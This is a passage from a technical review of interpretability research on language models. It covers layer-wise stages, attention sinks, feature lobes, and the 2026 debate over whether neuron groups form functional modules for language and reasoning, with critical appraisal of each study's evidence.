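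The excess of feedforward loops does not show that the loop has a function of its own. If every connection runs from an earlier feature to a later one, any three features that are all connected to each other must form a feedforward loop. The excess therefore shows only that connected features cluster, which they might do because they concern the same token or lie in nearby layers.

The rewired graphs also don't match their description. According to the post, all their connections point forwards, so they should contain no cycles and no pairs of features that influence each other. Yet the post reports that several patterns with such pairs are 15 to 17 standard deviations rarer in the real graphs, which is possible only if the rewired graphs contain them. A triangle whose connections point in random directions is a cycle a quarter of the time and a feedforward loop otherwise, so part of the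 excess of feedforward loops in the real graphs may just reflect the forward flow of information in a transformer.

Neuronpedia (2026), the platform that supplied the graphs, lists Kenney's tool among its community projects. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies on language models. Kenney compared different models on only one prompt. Architecture is the simplest explanation for the loops. Every later layer receives what a feature adds to the residual stream, so a direct route is available alongside every indirect one. The relative frequencies of the patterns were also similar across arithmetic, code, creative writing and other tasks, as one would expect if architecture were the main cause.

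### Deleting and swapping layers

Other researchers have asked whether a model's layers divide into stages. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and, in a separate test, swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was equally harmful in some.

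Residual connections explain much of this robustness. Suppose that two successive layers add Ax and Bx to a stream x, where A and B are matrices. The streams are then

normal order: x + Ax + Bx + BAx
swapped: x + Ax + Bx + ABx
first layer deleted: x + Bx

If each layer changes the stream by at most 10%, the swap changes the result by at most 2% of x, while the deletion can change it by up to 11% of x. Real layers are not linear, but Lad and colleagues also found that swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier reported that only the first layer of a transformer was crucial. It also cites a 2016 study in which image classifiers with skip connections tolerated the loss of a layer and those without them did not.

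Lad and colleagues proposed four stages, drawing on further measurements in 16 models from five families:

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that represent meaning | Simple classifiers can best tell a word's sense from the middle layers |
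| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into predictions | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely predictions | Neurons that suppress tokens multiply near the end |

In the first stage, for example, one head in a Pythia model gathers the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments" at their last token. For the second stage, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell if "bank" meant a river bank or a bank that someone had robbed. The classifier did best in the middle layers, where the model's next-token prediction, read directly from the residual stream, was still very uncertain.

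Researchers tested the last stage by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of a model made its final predictions more confident, while repeating an earlier block had less effect. Repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark scores.

### How clear the boundaries are

The deletions and swaps distinguish the ends of a model from its middle, but they do not separate the middle into stages, because all of it tolerates both changes. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling is based on neuron counts and on predictions read from the residual stream, both of which change gradually. For example, neurons that promote tokens first appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages,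 and that individual tokens may follow different paths. In the abstract of the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they call the account a hypothesis.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proposed three phases with a sharper boundary. In many models, the vector for the first token suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer in an early layer. Many heads then attend mostly to this uninformative token, which researchers call an attention sink, so they move little information between the other tokens. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the change happens at layer 5 whatever the text.

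The table of all the tokens' vectors also becomes compressed, meaning that one direction accounts for most of it. Let M be the squared length of the first vector, R the total squared length of the others, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the others point along the same line. The strongest direction's share of the total is at least

(M + αR) / (M + R)

If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 99 others, M is 10,000 and R is 99, so the share is at least 99%, even if α is zero. The researchers confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP layer's contribution to the first token, which prevented both the compression and the attention sinks. Because this compression comes from one very long vector, it is not by itself evidence that the other tokens carry less information.

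Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call their phases mixing (up to about 20% of the depth), compression (20 to 85%) and refinement (85 to 100%). The last phase begins roughly where Lad and colleagues' token-promoting neurons start to decline, but the three-phase account has no boundary at the midpoint. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) identifies three different stages, based on how strongly the activations depend on the language of the text. The model first shifts from words to concepts, then does language-independent processing, and finally returns to words. The number of stages therefore depends on what researchers measure. The accounts agree mainly that the first and last layers differ from those in between.

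Architecture affects the middle phase in particular. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer but no clear compression in models with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found no consistent compression in models that run the same layers repeatedly. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found signs of stages in transformers that make predictions from tables of data, but the stages were distributed differently across the layers, and swapping layers did more harm than in language models.

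Several causes probably contribute to the stages seen across a model's depth. A language model's inputs and training objective require it to turn tokens into useful features in its early layers and features into a prediction in its late layers. Residual connections make the middle layers easy to rearrange, and the type of attention influences whether compression occurs. Training also matters, since the long vectors, sinks and compression all emerged at around step 1,000 in the two Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed. Induction heads appear in Pythia models at about the same step, but timing alone is weak evidence that they cause the other changes.

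### Groups of features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that are active together also point in similar directions in activation space. They used about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. They compared the features to areas of the brain, although the features have no physical location in the model.

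They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features were active in each block. Several measures can express how often two features occur together. The one that worked best was the phi coefficient:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n₁ · n₁′ · n₂ · n₂′)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The first feature is active in n₁ blocks and inactive in n₁′, and the second is active in n₂ and inactive in n₂′. Suppose two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks. If they coincide in 15 blocks, φ is (15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / 1,600, or about 0.69. If they coincide in four, the number expected by chance, φ is zero.

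The researchers then used spectral clustering to group the features by these scores alone, without using the features' directions. With two groups, or "lobes", one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English features divided mainly into a group for dialogue and short messages and a group for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures the researchers tried.

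Li and colleagues tested whether the lobes also occupied different regions by grouping the features a second time, by direction alone, and measuring how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that of randomly shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features it had not seen, it was 74 standard deviations more accurate than classifiers trained on random directions.

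These tests rule out chance, but as with the n-cut scores of small image classifiers, a difference of many standard deviations can still be modest. Random directions are also a weak comparison. If two features point in similar directions, an activation that matches one will partly match the other, so both may fire on the same token. Some of the agreement could come from this overlap rather than from how the model organizes its knowledge. Counting features in blocks of 256 tokens reduces the problem, because two features can also count as occurring together when they fire on different tokens in the block. A stricter test would count only those cases.

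The training data probably explain which features belong to the same lobe, since code features, for example, seldom occur in parliamentary debates. It is less clear why features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. A shared direction for "this is code", added to every code feature, would produce the pattern. Li and colleagues did not explain the cause, and their main tests of lobes cover one autoencoder at one layer.

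They also looked for smaller arrangements, such as the parallelogram formed if the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" matches the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". Their first search found mostly noise, partly because directions unrelated to meaning, such as word length, distorted the shapes. Removing those directions made the shapes much clearer in the model's own activations. They did this with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the known relations between the words, so some improvement was to be expected.

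Bhalla and colleagues review other research that found that categories in language models form geometric shapes reflecting how their meanings are related. These findings describe where features lie. Li and colleagues' two tests similarly examined the directions of features and their joint activity. Neither test involved removing a lobe to see whether the model became worse at code or mathematics.

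## The 2026 dispute over functional modules in language models

In 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues claimed in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that language models develop largely separate groups of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. This claim is about functional rather than structural modularity. The researchers located the neurons that matter most for 46 tasks and showed that interfering with them harmed related tasks far more than unrelated ones.

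Other papers from the same year bear on whether such groups come from learning, whether they stay the same across examples, and whether single neurons are the right unit to study. Only one responds directly to Han and colleagues.

### Attribution patching

One form of ablation replaces a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on a slightly different prompt. The largest model that Han and colleagues studied has about 2.5 million MLP neurons, so testing them one at a time is impractical. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each replacement for all the neurons at once.

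The method needs pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Let m be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The attribution of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = ( zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative ) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which m changes as that activation rises. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the derivative is 0.4, its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Replacing its "keys" activation with its "key" activation should then lower the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron whose activation has no effect on the choice of verb gets an attribution of zero, however strongly it distinguishes the two nouns.

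The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between the two activations, so it can be wrong where the slope varies. Han and colleagues therefore used it only to choose neurons, then tested those neurons by actually replacing their activations.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The language tasks covered grammar and word categories. The formal reasoning tasks included arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks included predicting whether an object would float, and the social tasks included predicting how someone would feel after losing a competition.

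For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of selected neurons that the tasks shared by the number selected for either one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its four groups largely matched the four domains.

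In the ablation test, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another. They replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the alternative version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within the domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
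|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the averages because it has the most tasks, accounting for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs in the ablation test. If each domain counted equally, the average accuracy loss within a domain would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in loss was not statistically significant.

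The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing a neuron's activation with one from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas replacing it with an average activation only removes information. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using average activations reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses within each domain were still larger than losses outside it. However, the model could mostly do these tasks without the neurons' information, so the 25.9-point figure does not measure the effect of losing a module.

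### How much related tasks share

If two related tasks have 1,000 top neurons each and share 229 of them, their overlap is 229 / 1,771, or 12.9%. At this overlap, about 77% of a task's top neurons are not among the top neurons of a typical related task. Two tasks in different domains, with an overlap of 3.0%, would share 58 neurons, and two random sets of this size would share about one.

These numbers suggest families of tasks with partly overlapping neurons rather than four fixed sets that every task in a domain uses. Unrelated tasks also share many more neurons than chance would produce. Together, the 46 sets of 0.1% cover at most 4.6% of the model's MLP neurons.

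The separation weakens when the sets are larger. With the top 5% of neurons for each task, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. This is partly because larger sets overlap more by chance, but the division is also clearest among the few neurons with the strongest attribution.

### GPT-2 and the meaning of the prompts

The groups could result from the choice of prompts rather than how the model solves the tasks. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a prompt right 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3 to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Its reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing because it tended to prefer the same answer for both versions.

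Overlap in GPT-2 was still 2.67 times as high within domains as between them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was borderline significant. This fits the claim that groups form only for tasks a model can perform. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, so ability may not be the reason. The researchers call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker, but its standardized effect size was 0.37, more than half the lowest value in the large models, 0.68.

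The researchers also tested whether similar wording could explain the groups. They used four measures of similarity between the tasks' prompts, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. They then grouped the tasks by each measure and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, grouping by sentence embeddings scored 0.39, and grouping by the other three measures scored between 0.04 and 0.36.

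Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. The excess was 0.14 standard deviations after controlling for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after controlling for the other measures of prompt similarity. Similarity in meaning therefore probably explains a fair part of the overlap, but not all of it.

### Overlap before training

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, responded to Han and colleagues by asking when the groups form. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model twice from scratch and ran attribution patching at every early step on 14 of the same kinds of task. Eight were language tasks, four were physical and two were social. None tested formal reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 1% of neurons (983).

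Their main result concerns three tasks that test whether a noun agrees with the word "this", "that", "these" or "those" before it:

| Task | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Regular noun | that boy | those boys |
| Irregular noun | that axis | those axes |
| Noun after an adjective | this bad dish | these bad dishes |

Before training, the regular and irregular tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons, and each shared less than 3% with the adjective task. Li and Li compare the 15.3% with a baseline of 4.2% and conclude that the model's "modular map" exists before learning begins. The baseline is the average overlap of the two pairs that include the adjective task, measured after one training step. The comparison therefore shows that one pair of grammar tasks overlaps more than the other two pairs, but not that it overlaps more than pairs of tasks generally do.

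The way attribution is calculated may explain why the tasks differ in their first-layer neurons. The researchers measure attribution at the last token before the noun the model has to predict. This token differs between the two prompts in the regular and irregular tasks, but in the adjective task it is "bad" in both. Pythia's first MLP layer receives information only from the current token, so in the adjective task its neurons should respond identically to both prompts and have an attribution of exactly zero. Li and Li found none of that task's top neurons in the layer, compared with 39 to 45% for the other two tasks. But they also report that inserting a random word before the noun did not remove the first-layer neurons. This explanation does not account for that result, and they leave the cause open.

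Whatever the cause, the result shows that attribution patching can find a reproducible pattern of overlap in an untrained network, which weakens overlap as evidence for learned modules. Han and colleagues did not analyse untrained versions of their six models, and GPT-2, though weak, is trained.

The result does not show that the four domains exist before training. All three tasks belong to the language domain, but the pattern separates them from each other. For nearly all of the first 85 steps, the physical tasks overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains. An untrained model cannot do the tasks, so the result does not explain why interfering with a trained model's neurons harms related tasks more than unrelated ones.

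During training, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks stayed at 13 to 16% for 17 steps, then rose in two main jumps to between 53 and 61%. Only 10 to 22% of a task's top neurons at step 85 had been among its top neurons at step 1. The untrained network may therefore influence which tasks will share neurons, but it does not determine most of the neurons involved. Overlap rose and stayed higher only in language, the domain the model was learning. Han and colleagues would expect this from their GPT-2 result.

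### Components and neurons

The amount of overlap depends strongly on what one counts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out who received an object, copying a colour from the prompt, easy science questions, and hard science questions. They described each circuit once as a set of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once as a set of single MLP neurons.

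They estimated each unit's attribution using the gradient averaged over several points between the two prompts, which reduces the error from assuming a straight line. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

They then tested whether the circuits were consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if it contains most of the units the method selects for each example. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

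| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the whole model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of a typical example's units that are in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy loss from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent but not specific. All six tasks used many of the same MLP blocks, so removing the circuit for addition damaged another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were more specific, with little overlap between tasks except for the two sets of science questions, but they were not consistent.

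The two results are compatible because different tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP block. Han and colleagues likewise found that neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. The specificity of neuron circuits also supports their finding that interfering with selected neurons has selective effects.

The low consistency is harder to reconcile with the idea of a module. Han and colleagues summed each neuron's attribution over all of a task's examples. A neuron can get a high total by mattering a little in every example or a lot in a few. They did not report how often the same neurons were important from one example to the next. If most of the important neurons differ between examples, "the neurons for addition" describes a collection of examples better than it describes a fixed part of the model.

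Li and Subramani also found that neuron circuits for addition and Boolean logic hardly overlapped, although Han and colleagues would class both as formal reasoning. This is a weak counterexample, because removing the Boolean logic circuit did little damage and the method may not have found the neurons that matter. The choice of method made a large difference to the component circuits that Li and Subramani extracted. Circuits extracted for the same task with two attribution methods overlapped by 23% on average, while circuits extracted for two different tasks with one method overlapped by 56%.

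In the one model that Li and Subramani tested, sparse autoencoder feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so they did not combine the advantages of components and neurons.

### Connections for language and arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) studied the connections between components. Two tasks can use the same components and still have different circuits. If information flows from A to C and B to D in one task, and from A to D and B to C in another, the tasks share all four components but no connections.

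The researchers used ten tasks and five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They designed the tasks to separate ability from wording:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate with numerals | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Calculate with words | two times one plus three | five |
| Spell out | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |
| Find the first operation | 6 + 2 * 5 | 2 * 5 |
| Find the main word of the innermost phrase | many students study | students |

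For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections with the highest attribution. To test whether the circuit for task B could perform task A, they ran the model on an original prompt for A but replaced the signals on all connections outside B's circuit with those from the alternative prompt. If m is the score for the right answer relative to the wrong one, the result is

faithfulness = (m with B's circuit − m on the alternative) / (m on the original − m on the alternative)

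For example, if m is 4 on the original prompt, −2 on the alternative and 1 with only B's circuit intact, the faithfulness is 3/6, so the circuit recovers half of the difference.

The two calculation tasks had similar circuits despite their different wording. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling out the same expression were less similar. Circuits for arithmetic and for grammar generally could not do each other's tasks. This was true even of the circuits for finding the first operation and for finding the innermost phrase, although both tasks require working out which parts belong together.

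This helps answer the objection that Han and colleagues' semantic controls compared only the prompts. Tasks in the same domain often have similar answers too, and the answers can affect which neurons are selected. When Li and Li changed the answer words in artificial prompts, about 85% of the top neurons changed. The similar circuits for "5" and "five" suggest that the form of the answer does not fully determine the circuit, at least at the level of connections.

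The separation between arithmetic and language circuits is not complete. In the Llama model, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate reasonably well, possibly because it contained more connections than spelling out requires. Kisako and colleagues also warn that two circuits with little overlap are not necessarily independent, since a few shared connections may account for much of each circuit's performance. The circuit for finding the first operation did not group reliably with either arithmetic or language, so arithmetic may not be a single module.

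### Modules that no neuron belongs to

Two functions that use the same neurons can still be separable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for subspaces, which are sets of directions across many neurons.

In an invented example, two neurons carry two quantities, a and b:

h₁ = a + b
h₂ = a − b

Silencing either neuron damages both quantities. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals a and (h₁ − h₂)/2 equals b, so one can remove a alone by setting (h₁ + h₂)/2 to zero and converting back to h₁ and h₂.

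The researchers multiplied a layer's activations by a learned matrix Q and divided the result into three parts, one for each of the two functions and one for everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix. The most restricted kind could only sort the neurons into groups, the second could rotate the space, and the third could also stretch and skew it.

The researchers tested the method on small recurrent networks that had each learned 11 tasks, including pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They removed each part in turn and calculated a score by subtracting the larger of the two side effects from the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses. For instance, if the intended losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the side effects are 10 and 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

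In networks with tanh activations, selecting neurons by how much they varied in each task scored 0.00. Rotation scored 0.37, and matrices that could also stretch and skew scored 0.47. In networks with a smooth relative of ReLU, selecting neurons alone scored 0.59. A test of single neurons can therefore miss functional modules, and whether it does depends partly on the activation function.

The researchers also separated syntax from meaning in three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained Q so that one part would be similar for paraphrases and the other for sentences with the same grammatical structure. They then tested how well each part retrieved paraphrases and structural matches for new sentences. In one model, the syntax part's relative advantage at finding structural matches was 0.33 when Q could only sort neurons and 0.85 when it could rotate the space.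 The meaning part's relative advantage at finding paraphrases rose from 0.16 to 0.67.

### Could the method always find a module?

A matrix trained to separate two functions might succeed even if the network does not process them separately. Suppose the activations contain a·u + b·v, where u and v are any two different directions. A matrix that can stretch and skew the space can always move u onto one axis and v onto another. The matrix can therefore separate two properties whenever each can be read from the activations along its own direction.

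Saha and colleagues tested this concern with several controls. In recurrent networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, learned matrices scored 0.26 on average. Random matrices with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method failed on pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, with scores of about 0.05 or less. In an image classifier, it could not separate randomly assigned labels, nor could it separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity.

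These controls show that the method does not produce a module for every pair of labels. In the recurrent networks, removing a part also changed what the network could do, so the parts are more than a convenient way to read out information.

The evidence is weaker for language models, where the researchers tested retrieval but did not remove the syntax or meaning subspace to see what the model could no longer do. In their own networks that judged motion or colour, one direction predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Syntax and meaning may likewise be easy to read from separate subspaces without the model using them separately. The training examples also varied syntax and meaning independently, which makes the two easier to separate. Some of the separation may come from the words themselves, which a comparison with an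 untrained language model could help test.

### Modules without predefined tasks

Researchers can also look for modules without choosing the tasks first. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided the neurons and the input texts of three Qwen models into matching groups. Their algorithm moved neurons and texts between groups to increase

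average activation within the groups × balance of the group sizes

The second factor keeps the algorithm from creating one huge group and several tiny ones.

With ten or more groups, the researchers identified modules for programming, mathematics and writing. They used a language model to summarize the texts that activated each module. With more groups, programming split into areas such as debugging and software systems. With five groups, one combined mathematics and code, like Han and colleagues' formal reasoning domain. Li, Michaud and colleagues had also found a group of sparse autoencoder features for code and mathematics.

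This agreement is encouraging because the method did not start from the four domains. But the algorithm assigned every neuron to exactly one module, so it could not detect overlap between modules. Activation within groups also rose each time the researchers increased the number of groups, so the results do not indicate a natural number of modules. In the largest model, with 15 groups, a simple classifier identified a text's category from its module activations 82% of the time, compared with 79% for a standard clustering method. Yu and colleagues did not report disrupting any module, so the groups show which neurons are active together rather than which ones a task needs.

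### Comparisons with the brain

Han and colleagues chose their four domains to match four networks in the human brain. One supports language, one formal reasoning and other demanding tasks, one physical reasoning, and one reasoning about other people's minds. They assigned each task to a network using earlier neuroscience, without comparing the models with brain recordings, and acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks on people in a scanner. The match is in how the tasks are grouped, not in physical layout. Brain networks occupy particular places, while the neurons for the models' four domains are mixed together in the same layers.

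The comparison with brains is still relevant to why specialization develops. One proposed reason in brains is that using few neurons at a time saves energy. Language models are not under pressure to save energy in training, so that pressure cannot be necessary for specialization in general. Han and colleagues suggest instead that using separate neurons keeps different computations from interfering with each other, but they did not test this. Li and Li object that interference cannot have produced a pattern that exists before learning. Their objection applies to the overlap among grammar tasks and does not settle why the four domains separate.

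The separation of arithmetic from language has a parallel in people. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Varley and colleagues of patients who had severe difficulty with grammar but could still do calculations with nested parts. They also cite evidence that the structure of an arithmetic expression can affect how people process a sentence afterwards, but they found no comparable link in the language models.

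Saha and colleagues compared model activations with brain recordings. Directions that represented an image's style better predicted activity in early visual areas, while those that represented its content better predicted activity in higher areas. In the brain's language areas, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the syntax subspace, but the complete activations predicted it best. Good predictions show that the model and the brain contain related information, but not that the brain separates syntax from meaning in the same way. Earlier brain-scan studies found no reliable division between the two within the language network.

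### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Unit | Main comparison | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Neurons | Other domains, GPT-2 and similarity of prompts | Replace activations with those from another prompt |
| Li and Li | Neurons | Similar grammar tasks at the start of training | None |
| Li and Subramani | Components, neurons and features | Other tasks' circuits and random sets of equal size | Set activations to zero |
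| Kisako and colleagues | Connections | Other tasks' circuits | Keep one circuit and corrupt the rest |
| Saha and colleagues | Subspaces | Random matrices and shuffled labels | Remove subspaces, in recurrent networks only |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons, each in one module | Other clustering methods | None |

The studies disagree about whether a module has to consist of particular neurons. Han and colleagues define their groups as sets of particular neurons, whereas Saha and colleagues allow a module to be a subspace that involves every neuron. Under the second definition, shared neurons are not evidence against modularity, so Han and colleagues may have underestimated how separate the domains are. Removing subspaces for physical and social reasoning from one of their models would test this.

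Han and colleagues ask whether tasks overlap more within domains than between them, while Li and Li ask how much of the overlap existed before training. Tasks could overlap more within domains even in an untrained model. Analysing all 46 tasks in untrained copies of the six models would show how much of the gap between 12.9% and 3.0% depends on learning.

Replacing or removing activations tests whether certain neurons are necessary, while keeping one circuit and corrupting everything else tests whether that circuit is sufficient. Han and colleagues tested only whether their neurons were necessary. Language neurons could be necessary for grammar and still depend on much of the rest of the model, including neurons that every domain uses. If a module is supposed to carry out its function largely by itself, each domain's neurons would also have to pass the sufficiency test, which Kisako and colleagues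 applied to connections.
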